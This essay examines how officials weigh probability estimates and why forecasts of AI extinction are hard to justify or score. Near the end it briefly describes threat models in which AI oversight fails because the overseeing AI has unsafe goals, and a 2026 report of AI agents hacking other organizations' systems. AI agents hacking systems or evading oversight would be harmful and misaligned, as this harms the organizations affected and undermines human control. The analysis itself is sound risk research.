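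January 1, 2000, passed with few serious failures. One of the worst was the breakdown of a ground system that processed images from American spy satellites. Critics pointed out that Italy and Russia had prepared much less and were also nearly unharmed. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from the corrected programs that American companies sold abroad.

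## What experiments with officials show

The cases so far differ in too many ways to show whether the source of a probability matters by itself. NASA's managers ignored rocket statistics, for example, but they also had a program to protect. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as who supplied a number, and randomly assign people to different versions. A few teams have done this with climate negotiators, military officers and civilian security officials. The participants were not making real decisions, so their answers are better evidence of what officials notice in an estimate than of what they would do about it.

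### How far climate negotiators moved toward the models

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, and the rest had other roles in climate policy. Interviewers asked how likely it was that the world in 2100 would be less than 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C or more than 4 °C warmer than before industrialization if countries kept their pledges. The conference agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C, but the median participant put the chance of less than 2 °C at 8%.

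The interviewers then told participants to assume one possible path for emissions, showed them how much warming 30 climate models predicted on that path, and asked for the probabilities again. Nineteen percent copied the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved toward it, and 18% didn't change their answers.

Most of the moves were small. To measure the distance between two sets of answers, the researchers squared the difference in each of the four probabilities, added the squares and took the square root. Shifting 10 percentage points from one temperature range to another gives a distance of 0.14. On average, participants started 0.41 away from the models' forecast, moved 0.21, and ended 0.32 away. They closed only about a fifth of the gap, partly because some of the movement was not toward the forecast.

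Participants may have had good reasons for moving so little. Bosetti and colleagues note in the journal version that people who knew the forecasts were controversial could reasonably have kept more of their own view. Some may also have doubted the emissions path and based their answers on the one they expected. Negotiators stayed further from the forecast than other participants, possibly because they were reluctant to depart from their country's official position.

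The researchers also tested three ways of showing the forecast. Some participants saw a box covering the middle 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the average. Others also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third group saw a dot for every model. People who saw every model were more likely to move toward the forecast in a given temperature range, but their advantage in overall distance was not statistically significant. Participants rated all three formats about equally credible, so seeing the models disagree didn't seem to undermine their trust.

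In May 2016 the researchers repeated the experiment with business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock climate negotiation. The paper gives their number as both 140 and 113. The students' initial beliefs were similar to the officials', but they moved further toward the models, and 25% copied the forecast almost exactly. They were also less sure of their first answers, with a median confidence of 4 out of 7, compared with 5 for the officials.

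Officials gave less weight to a model-based estimate than to their own opinion, even though the models came from an IPCC report. No one in the experiment received an expert judgment instead, so it can't show whether officials would have given one even less weight.

### Advice from an algorithm or from a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared the two kinds of source directly. They measured weight on advice, which is how far someone moves toward a suggested number as a share of the distance to it:

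weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If you guess that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hear someone else's estimate of 170 and settle on 160, you have given the advice a weight of 50%. People typically give advice a weight of 30–35%, although they would usually be more accurate if they averaged the two estimates.

In one experiment, 202 members of the public guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Those who read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged people's guesses. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the results of a similar experiment, the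 researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, along with 301 members of the public. Besides guessing the man's weight, participants estimated the probability of three events and then saw a second estimate for each: 20% that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, 12% that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and 54% that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by mid-2017. Some participants read that these second estimates came from an algorithm, and others that they were averages from a forecasting tournament.

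The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the usual 30%. When the advice was said to come from an algorithm, they were also less accurate than the public because they ignored more of it. That comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them, since the United States imposed sanctions two days before the end of 2016.

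Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether officials prefer calculated numbers. It gives no sign that they do, but the evidence is weak. With about 35 professionals reading each description, and one answer from each, a study would reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. The difference among members of the public who guessed the man's weight was smaller, at 0.42. The professionals answered four questions, which helps somewhat. Participants also learned nothing about how the algorithm worked, so they could check it no more easily than they could check the forecasters. Finally, Logg and colleagues measured changes in belief, which an official can make without spending any money.

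Logg and colleagues note that in earlier studies people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A model may therefore lose its initial advantage with officials once they have seen it fail.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. Their training may explain this, but the researchers couldn't test that. Because a target is either hostile or not, the task also provides little evidence about how anyone would treat a 5% chance of disaster.

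### How well founded an estimate is

Officials may care less about whether a number came from a model than about how much evidence supports it. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this in 2016 with 223 students at the National War College in Washington, where mid-career military officers and civilian officials study. Each student read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot.

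In the rescue scenario, intelligence analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound at either 60% or 75%. The scenario also varied whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their estimate. The researchers chose each of these details at random so they could see its effect separately.

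Support for acting rose when the probability was higher, when the analysts agreed and when more investigation was unlikely to change the estimate. Better evidence also seemed to raise support, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The quality of the evidence most affected whether students thought the decision would be hard to defend to the public. This suggests officials may be willing to act on a poorly supported judgment while expecting trouble if they have to explain it.

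The table gives average support for delaying the decision, from 1 to 7.

| | More study could change the estimate | More study would not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Students wanted to wait when more study could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more study would not change it, disagreement alone raised support for waiting by 0.7 points. Disagreement was an odd reason to wait in that case, because delay was unlikely to settle it. An official who thinks this way could postpone a decision for years while experts continue to disagree, as they have about Antarctic ice.

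The students in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment wanted to wait when analysts disagreed, while the Paris participants were at least as responsive when they could see climate models disagreeing as when they could not. Officials may expect models to differ but take disagreement among analysts as a sign that somebody is wrong. This is only a guess, because the experiments covered very different subjects.

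The scenario may have mattered more than the evidence behind the probability. Average support was 4.9 for the hostage rescue and 2.7 for the travel restrictions, which would have affected far more people. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against reading much into overall support in a survey, because real decisions involve many other pressures.

### Officials' dislike of unknown odds

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people choose the first urn, although nothing suggests that the second has fewer red balls. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

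At the Paris conference, Berger and Bosetti offered participants bets on urns of red and black balls with different kinds of uncertainty about what was inside. They collected data from 80 policymakers and then ran a laboratory experiment with 189 university students, according to the summary *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022). Todesco reports in *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do* that the participants came from 52 countries and included researchers, journalists and business representatives, so "policymakers" is a broad term here.

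Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, found that the policymakers they studied generally disliked ambiguity. Participants who were better with numbers responded differently to bets with two stages of known odds, but they were no less averse to unknown odds. So teaching officials more statistics might not make them comfortable with a disputed estimate.

In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, an earlier working paper, Berger and Bosetti (2016) tested whether people combine several possible probabilities into one, as in the example of the two urns of marbles above. Most students and policymakers did so in simple cases when they knew the odds of getting each urn, but most did not when those odds were a matter of opinion. An official whose advisers give different probabilities has the second kind of problem, as Obama did before the bin Laden raid.

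Ambiguity could make officials more cautious instead of making them ignore judgmental warnings. Suppose a flood barrier costs $6 million, and a flood would do $100 million of damage. If the chance of a flood is 5%, the expected damage is $5 million, so the barrier isn't worth building. If one expert says 1% and another says 9%, the average is still 5%, but an official who dislikes ambiguity will give extra weight to the 9% and may decide to build. If the experts instead disagree about whether the barrier would work, the same official may decide not to build. Ambiguity aversion therefore leads to inaction mainly when the benefit of acting is uncertain.

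### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Experts who judge a risk can describe it in words or give a number. Critics worry that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to act on it. A 2007 American intelligence estimate avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend."

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether stating probabilities as numbers rather than words changes support for risky actions. Their participants were 407 people in two military education programs, most of them senior officers, and members of the public. Participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue. Half saw phrases such as "likely," and the other half saw the corresponding numbers, such as 65%. They rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to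 7.

Stating probabilities as numbers instead of words made people more cautious. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public, who read three scenarios, numbers reduced support for acting by 0.45 on average.

The result was less clear in the other group of 208 officials. Across nine versions of the scenarios, numbers lowered their support for acting by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. But their support fell by 0.92 on the only version that the 199 officials in the first group had read, a rescue with middling odds. The effect on support for acting is therefore fairly consistent for that version and uncertain for the others.

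Friedman and colleagues don't know why numbers had this effect. One possible reason is that numbers make the overall odds easier to see. The scenario warned that the hostages would almost certainly die if the raid failed. Both groups read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if so. As numbers, these estimates were 65% and 80%. Multiplied together, they give a 52% chance of success, which few readers would infer from the words alone.

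The experiments bear on whether officials disregard judgmental estimates, because every probability in the scenarios was a judgment. The scenarios warned that the analysts' views were subjective and their information incomplete. Participants still generally supported actions with good odds and opposed those with poor odds. In the 1976 swine flu decision, no adviser gave a number. A stated probability of 2% to 20% might have made officials more willing to store the vaccine and wait.

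### Officials' own estimates

Officials also compare other people's estimates with their own, which are often badly calibrated. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to answer 35 questions about foreign policy, either with a percentage or with one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain." The officials who used percentages were about 14% less accurate by Brier score because they gave more extreme answers. The phrases partly prevented this, since even "almost certain" covered a range of probabilities. Most of the loss of accuracy came from the weakest participants. Those who scored better than the median were about equally accurate in either format.

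*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports a survey of 1,894 security officials that also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a two-minute explanation, before they began, that earlier groups had been overconfident and would nearly all have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who hadn't read it (lower is better). Almost all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers.

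That is a real gain for two minutes' work, but even the trained officials did worse on average than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the lesson lasted until the next day or until their next real decision.

Another part of the survey suggests that people lean toward believing whatever possibility they are asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions the sums averaged 110%. An official asked only how likely a particular disaster is may therefore start with a guess somewhat too high.

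Official reports may be better than these quick answers. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts in which Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, and suggests that their organization may have overcorrected their intuitions. But intuition still matters when an official alone reads someone else's estimate. The Paris participants were more confident in their first answers than the students were and moved less toward the models.

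### The missing direct test

None of these experiments tested whether policymakers would act differently on the same probability of a disaster depending on whether it was attributed to a model or to expert judgment. Logg and colleagues came closest, but their sample was small, they said little about the algorithm, and they measured only belief. The claim that governments discount judgmental estimates therefore still seems not to have been tested directly.

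A better experiment would recruit officials who handle risks, such as emergency planners, health regulators and legislative staff. All would read the same estimate, perhaps a 10% chance of a severe pandemic within five years. Half would read that researchers had calculated it from past outbreaks with published equations, and half that a panel of experts had judged it from the evidence. To avoid lying, the experimenters would first get an estimate from each source and proceed only if the two matched. They would also give both groups the same range around the estimate, so that a difference in ambiguity couldn't explain the result.

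The researchers could also tell some participants, chosen at random, that a national academy of sciences had endorsed the estimate, and tell the others that it came from a single research team. Separately, they could tell a random subset that governments had agreed beforehand to act once the chance passed 5%. Each participant would then revise their own estimate, divide a fixed budget between pandemic preparation and other needs, and decide whether to act now or wait.

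If officials put less money toward the judged risk than the modeled one in every version, the common claim that judgmental estimates move them less would have solid support. If the gap disappeared when an academy endorsed the number, officials would mostly be responding to who vouched for it. If it disappeared when there was an agreed threshold, a rule like the asteroid network's might work just as well for judgments. A smaller third group could get the model in a spreadsheet and change its assumptions. Comparing this group with people who only read that a model existed would show whether officials value being able to check a number or just respond to the word "model."

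The experiment would need about 175 officials in each group, or 350 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the model and the expert panel. Testing whether an endorsement changes that difference by the same amount would take about four times as many people, or 1,400. Friedman surveyed more officials than that, but it took him nineteen sessions over eight years.

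## Whether an official can justify the number in public

The students in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment expected decisions based on poor evidence to be hard to defend in public. Officials who act on a probability will eventually be asked where it came from. They can support an asteroid estimate with an orbit and a list of observations, but for an estimate of AI extinction they can usually point only to the people who gave it.

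### Three ways to answer a skeptic

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a legitimate government must be able to justify the probabilities it acts on, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, since bettors can ignore them. A company that has to stop releasing its AI models has no such choice, and officials can give it a reason only if the forecaster has explained the estimate to them.

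Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways. She can cite how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do. She can also derive the probability from a reliable theory of how the event comes about. In a Sherlock Holmes story they cite, Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, so he only has to count the possibilities. Finally, a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning can ask people to trust her because her earlier forecasts were good.

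Asteroid estimates rest on counts of thousands of small impacts and on the physics of orbits. The estimates can still differ widely, as the two background rates for an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 did, but a skeptic can trace the difference to particular data and equations.

Human extinction from AI has no past frequency, and people disagree about which past events resemble it. In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander calls it "reference class tennis" when each side keeps proposing comparisons that favor its own view.

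Some researchers have tried to supply a theory by estimating how much computing the human brain does and assuming that an AI would need about as much to match it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this assumption is far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and that it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive AI. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Extinction requires all four to fail. If you give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of extinction is 6.25%.

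*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how easily that figure changes. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI has safe goals. If half the methods of oversight depend on that, oversight has a 75% chance of failing once AI's goals have turned out to be unsafe, and the probability of extinction rises to 9.4%. If we instead add an unknown fifth way to survive to the original four, also with a 50% chance of failing, the probability drops to 3.1%. If the unknown part contains four such ways, it drops to 0.39%. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, without any new evidence about AI.

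Grossi concludes that nobody can responsibly give a number, or even a range, for the probability that AI causes extinction, only a probability that depends on assumptions about the unknown possibilities. That seems too strong, because his example relies on giving 50% to anything one knows nothing about, a rule he admits is controversial, and people who study AI know something about each step. But an official who presented his 6.25% at a public hearing would have trouble answering a critic who had divided up the possibilities differently.

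### Why officials under suspicion want rules

Narayanan and Kapoor write that officials ought to be able to justify a number in public. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation of why officials want to in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*. He argued that people turn to calculation by fixed rules when others don't trust their judgment. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restates the argument with the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways.

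A 1936 law allowed the Army Corps of Engineers to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. At first the calculations could be loose, because the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts. But spending on dams and waterways grew enormously, and so did the opposition. Electricity companies saw public dams as unfair competition, and railroads objected to canals for the same reason. They sent representatives to congressional hearings to make the Corps explain how it had sampled, how much freight it expected on a waterway and what interest rate it had assumed. The companies won few of these battles, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

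The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. They measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Afterward, the government moved toward uniform methods and hired economists to apply them. Agencies gave up some of their freedom to plan in exchange for figures that were easier to defend.

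American accountants made a similar trade less willingly. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that investors should rely on professional judgment, because a company's figures can mislead without expert interpretation. Government regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in the accounts without standard categories they could understand on their own. The regulators largely won, even though, as Porter notes, perfectly legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. An official may sensibly choose a worse guide because opponents can check it.

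By this account, judgment works best in small groups whose members know one another. That fits the bin Laden raid, where Obama could question the analysts himself and didn't have to defend their estimates in public first. It also suggests that the weight judgment carries may differ between countries. *In Numbers We Trust*, Ravetz's (1997) review of Porter's book, contrasts Britain's informal and paternalistic style of regulation with America's open, quantitative and adversarial one. In Victorian England, actuaries persuaded the government to rely on their skill instead of imposing standard accounts on insurance firms. Ravetz blames official complacency for much of the later epidemic of mad cow disease, so trusting insiders can also do harm.

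Porter's history offers a plausible motive for discounting judgment, but it doesn't cover estimates of disaster or measure how often officials discount judgment. The same motive could lead them to accept a bad calculation, since a number can follow a rule and still be wrong. NASA's managers had a calculated failure rate for the Shuttle that came from their own staff's guesses.

Officials can also defend a number by describing the procedure that produced it. IPCC authors have to explain in writing how they reached a judgment, and governments have used their ranges for decades. A skeptic may still reject the result but can see who made the judgment and what evidence they considered.

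### Whether a record can prove skill at rare events

A forecaster without a frequency or a theory to cite can still point to her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record could show skill at judging tiny probabilities. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability, while forecaster G never gives one below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

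Those totals assume that F and G answer different questions. F might then get many questions that are close to coin flips, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while G gets easy ones. This luck outweighs F's tiny advantage. In a tournament, however, everyone can answer the same questions, so the luck affects both equally. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out that case, so the calculation below is not theirs.

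The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so scores closer to zero are better. F and G give the same answer, and get the same score, unless the true probability is below 1%. If the true probability is 0.5%, for example, F says 0.5% and G says 1%. F then scores 0.005 higher than G if the event doesn't happen, and 0.69 lower if it does, because F gave it half the probability G did. The event has a 99.5% chance of not happening, so F scores about 0.0015 higher on average.

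Call G's minimum ε and the true probability p, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G tie, F's gain per question and its variance are:

average gain ≈ ∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + ε − p] dp = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

variance ≈ ∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

After N questions, F's lead averages N × ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √(N × ε²/4). If leads follow a bell curve, F is ahead 95% of the time once the average lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations, which gives:

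N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 10.8 / ε²

With a minimum of 1%, that comes to about 108,000 questions. The variance is about 0.000025 per question, while Narayanan and Kapoor estimate 0.1 for one forecaster's scores. The same method gives about 8/ε² for the Brier score.

| What F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions, with probabilities spread from 0 to 1 | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
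| The same questions, all with probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

The bell curve is a rough fit here because only about five of the rare events would happen in 108,000 questions, so one more or less makes a big difference. Allowing for this raises the number of questions needed under the logarithmic score to about 14/ε². That is 140,000 questions of all kinds, or 1,400 if every question is about an event with a probability below 1%. Either way, about seven rare events have to happen before F is reliably ahead. Seven are also needed if G's minimum is one in 10,000, but seeing that many would take about 140,000 rare-event questions.

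A large overestimate is easier to detect than a small one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is one in a million. By her estimates, about three should happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Systematic overestimates of rare risks can therefore be detected when forecasters answer enough questions about such risks, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that they are "simply empirically undetectable."

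This doesn't justify forecasts of AI extinction. F and G agree perfectly on ordinary events, but real forecasters disagree about those too, so a comparison of real forecasters would need to use only questions about rare events, chosen before the outcomes were known. A tournament could probably find 1,400 such questions about dam failures, coups and record floods, but a diligent forecaster can look up how often those events have happened. Doing well on them wouldn't show that she can judge an event with no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an election expert who announces that aliens will land within a year, which her record on elections wouldn't persuade anyone to believe.

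If a forecast of extinction came true, there would also be nobody left to score it. Researchers have instead tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, and found it as accurate as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would work for AI extinction, because people with little evidence might predict the median from the last tournament. Their answers would then converge without becoming more accurate.

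### What happens when few rare events occur

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a related result for forecasts that give a range, such as the largest loss a bank should expect on 97.5% of trading days. The evidence for comparing two forecasters grows with the number of days on which the outcome falls outside a range, not the total number of days. That happens on only about six of the 250 trading days in a year.

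Coelho also found that over short records, a standard statistical test tends to favor the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which one is better. He compared models of losses on seven stock indices over 250-day periods. The remaining days contradicted the test 18.4% of the time when it significantly favored the less cautious model, and 6.9% of the time when it favored the more cautious one. Disaster forecasts have the same problem, because in quiet years whoever gives the lowest probabilities scores slightly better on every question, and a forecaster who always says 0% scores best. An official who compares short records could easily pick the most complacent forecaster.

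Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite error. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should pick the higher end of her range. They acknowledge in a footnote that her best answer is really the average of the probabilities she considers possible. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is one in 10,000 but thinks there's a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her average is about 1%, a hundred times the figure she thinks is probably right. That is the right number for calculating expected losses, but an official who told the public only that "the forecaster says 1%" would leave out that she thinks the risk is probably much lower.

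Scoring may help even less with forecasts of quantities, such as how high a flood will be. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), proper scoring rules, which reward people for stating what they believe, cannot reliably distinguish forecasts that treat extreme outcomes differently.

One way to get more rare events is to simulate them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a city-building game derived from SimCity, in which disasters sometimes strike. They paused each city, replayed its future 1,000 times with different random events, and counted how often each outcome occurred to closely estimate its true probability. They then gave 24 AI language models a report on the city and asked for forecasts. On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts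 ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better than a constant forecast of 5% would have.

Some of that overestimation comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. If they pick events because the true probability is low, a forecaster with incomplete information will tend to overestimate them, even if she is well calibrated overall. Still, people could take the same kind of test, and with many more replays it could cover much rarer events. Errors in a simulation may also reveal similar errors in real forecasts. In another game, the models set their upper estimates for the distant future too low, and they did the same for historical US measles cases. But events in SimCity are no more like AI extinction than elections are.

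Officials could at least check how much they can learn from a forecasting record before relying on it. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking in advance whether the expected amount of data could distinguish two forecasts. Few forecasting records on existential risk would pass this check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so an official can't use the scores to choose between the two groups' median estimates of AI extinction risk, which were far apart. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers will check whether the people who forecast well over five to eight years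 hold different views about long-term existential risks, once the questions about 2030 resolve.

### The case for using the numbers anyway

Leech and Yagudin's review for IFP makes a practical argument for consulting forecasters. The best expert on a subject may beat the average forecaster, but an official often can't tell who the best expert is. Because forecasters have public scores, she may be choosing between an excellent forecaster and an average expert. Experts may also hide their opinions to protect their jobs or reputations. On 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. These are good reasons to consult forecasters about next month's cases, but nobody has comparable scores for forecasts of AI extinction.

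Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus when she replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends giving probabilities even for events without a clear reference class. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility." The Metaculus estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Readers could see the danger rising, which no single article would have shown them. The forecast was useful even though the event was nearly unique, but new evidence arrived almost daily and the question resolved within months. Narayanan and Kapoor think little evidence could change anyone's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

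Hickman also argues that numbers show where people disagree, using the example of someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts off US power for a day, and would raise her extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. These three numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times her overall estimate. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if she had only called the risk negligible. Officials can check any set of estimates for this kind of contradiction without knowing where the numbers came from. If they find one, they have a reason to send the estimates back, though estimates that are consistent can still be wrong.

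Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they think forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs, could help policymakers. But they object to restricting people based on an estimate of extinction risk.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They write much less about why estimates might be too low, explaining that people use the high ones to justify limiting freedom. They add that a low estimate would need the same scrutiny if someone used it to justify restrictions.

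The AI Snake Oil essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment under it, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. He agreed with the essay's recommendation of policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether policies should not also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in 10,000 by the same standards. Alexander's blog post makes a similar point about an imaginary alien starship a hundred miles long. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do wouldn't make the chance that they kill us 1%.

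Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, pointed out that officials also have to explain what a policy would change. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's chance of impact as if nobody will deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. A single overall probability of extinction from AI therefore can't justify any particular law. Sharpe thinks such probabilities are useless, but a forecaster could still compare two specific policies.

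The argument from legitimacy is strongest when a government forces people to give something up, because it owes them reasons and "several experts said 5%" is a poor one. But the argument doesn't settle who should have to prove their case before a risky product goes on sale. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a new medicine is safe before they can sell it, and regulators don't first have to estimate the chance that it will kill someone. Legislators put that burden on drug companies and could put it on AI developers too, but they would have to defend that choice, including its cost to the developers and their customers.

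Officials may also have to defend doing nothing, as Mathews realized when he backed the swine flu program in 1976. People who would die in a disaster deserve an explanation as much as people who would lose money from efforts to prevent it.

How much an official has to prove therefore depends on what she wants to do. If she wants to ban a whole class of AI models, she needs more than an unexplained 10% estimate of extinction risk. If she wants companies to report serious accidents, she needs much less. Accidents can hurt people without threatening everyone, so she could defend the rule even to someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million.

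## Estimates of AI extinction and how lawmakers have reacted

For years, AI researchers published probabilities of human extinction and few lawmakers reacted. Many did in September 2026, but they heard the estimate together with news that someone had resigned and that AI agents had hacked into other organizations' systems.

### Where the estimates come from

Survey estimates of AI extinction risk depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. A narrower question asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. As a group, the researchers gave the narrower outcome a higher probability, even though it can't be more likely than the broader outcome that includes it.

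In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts spent months debating the same questions. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures mainly show what people thought in 2022. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to work out why. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

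Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) charts the results of a newer survey, in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Assuming that AI development carried on as usual, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% from false information. Since they thought false information could cause such harm, they presumably had something much milder than extinction in mind.

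Well-known individuals have also given personal figures in interviews and posts. Scribner lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told CNN in August 2026 that the chance was 10–20%, but added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess."

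| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| MIT and Queensland panel | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
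| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |

### Why the figures differ so much

The estimates vary partly because people define "doom" differently. Scribner points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

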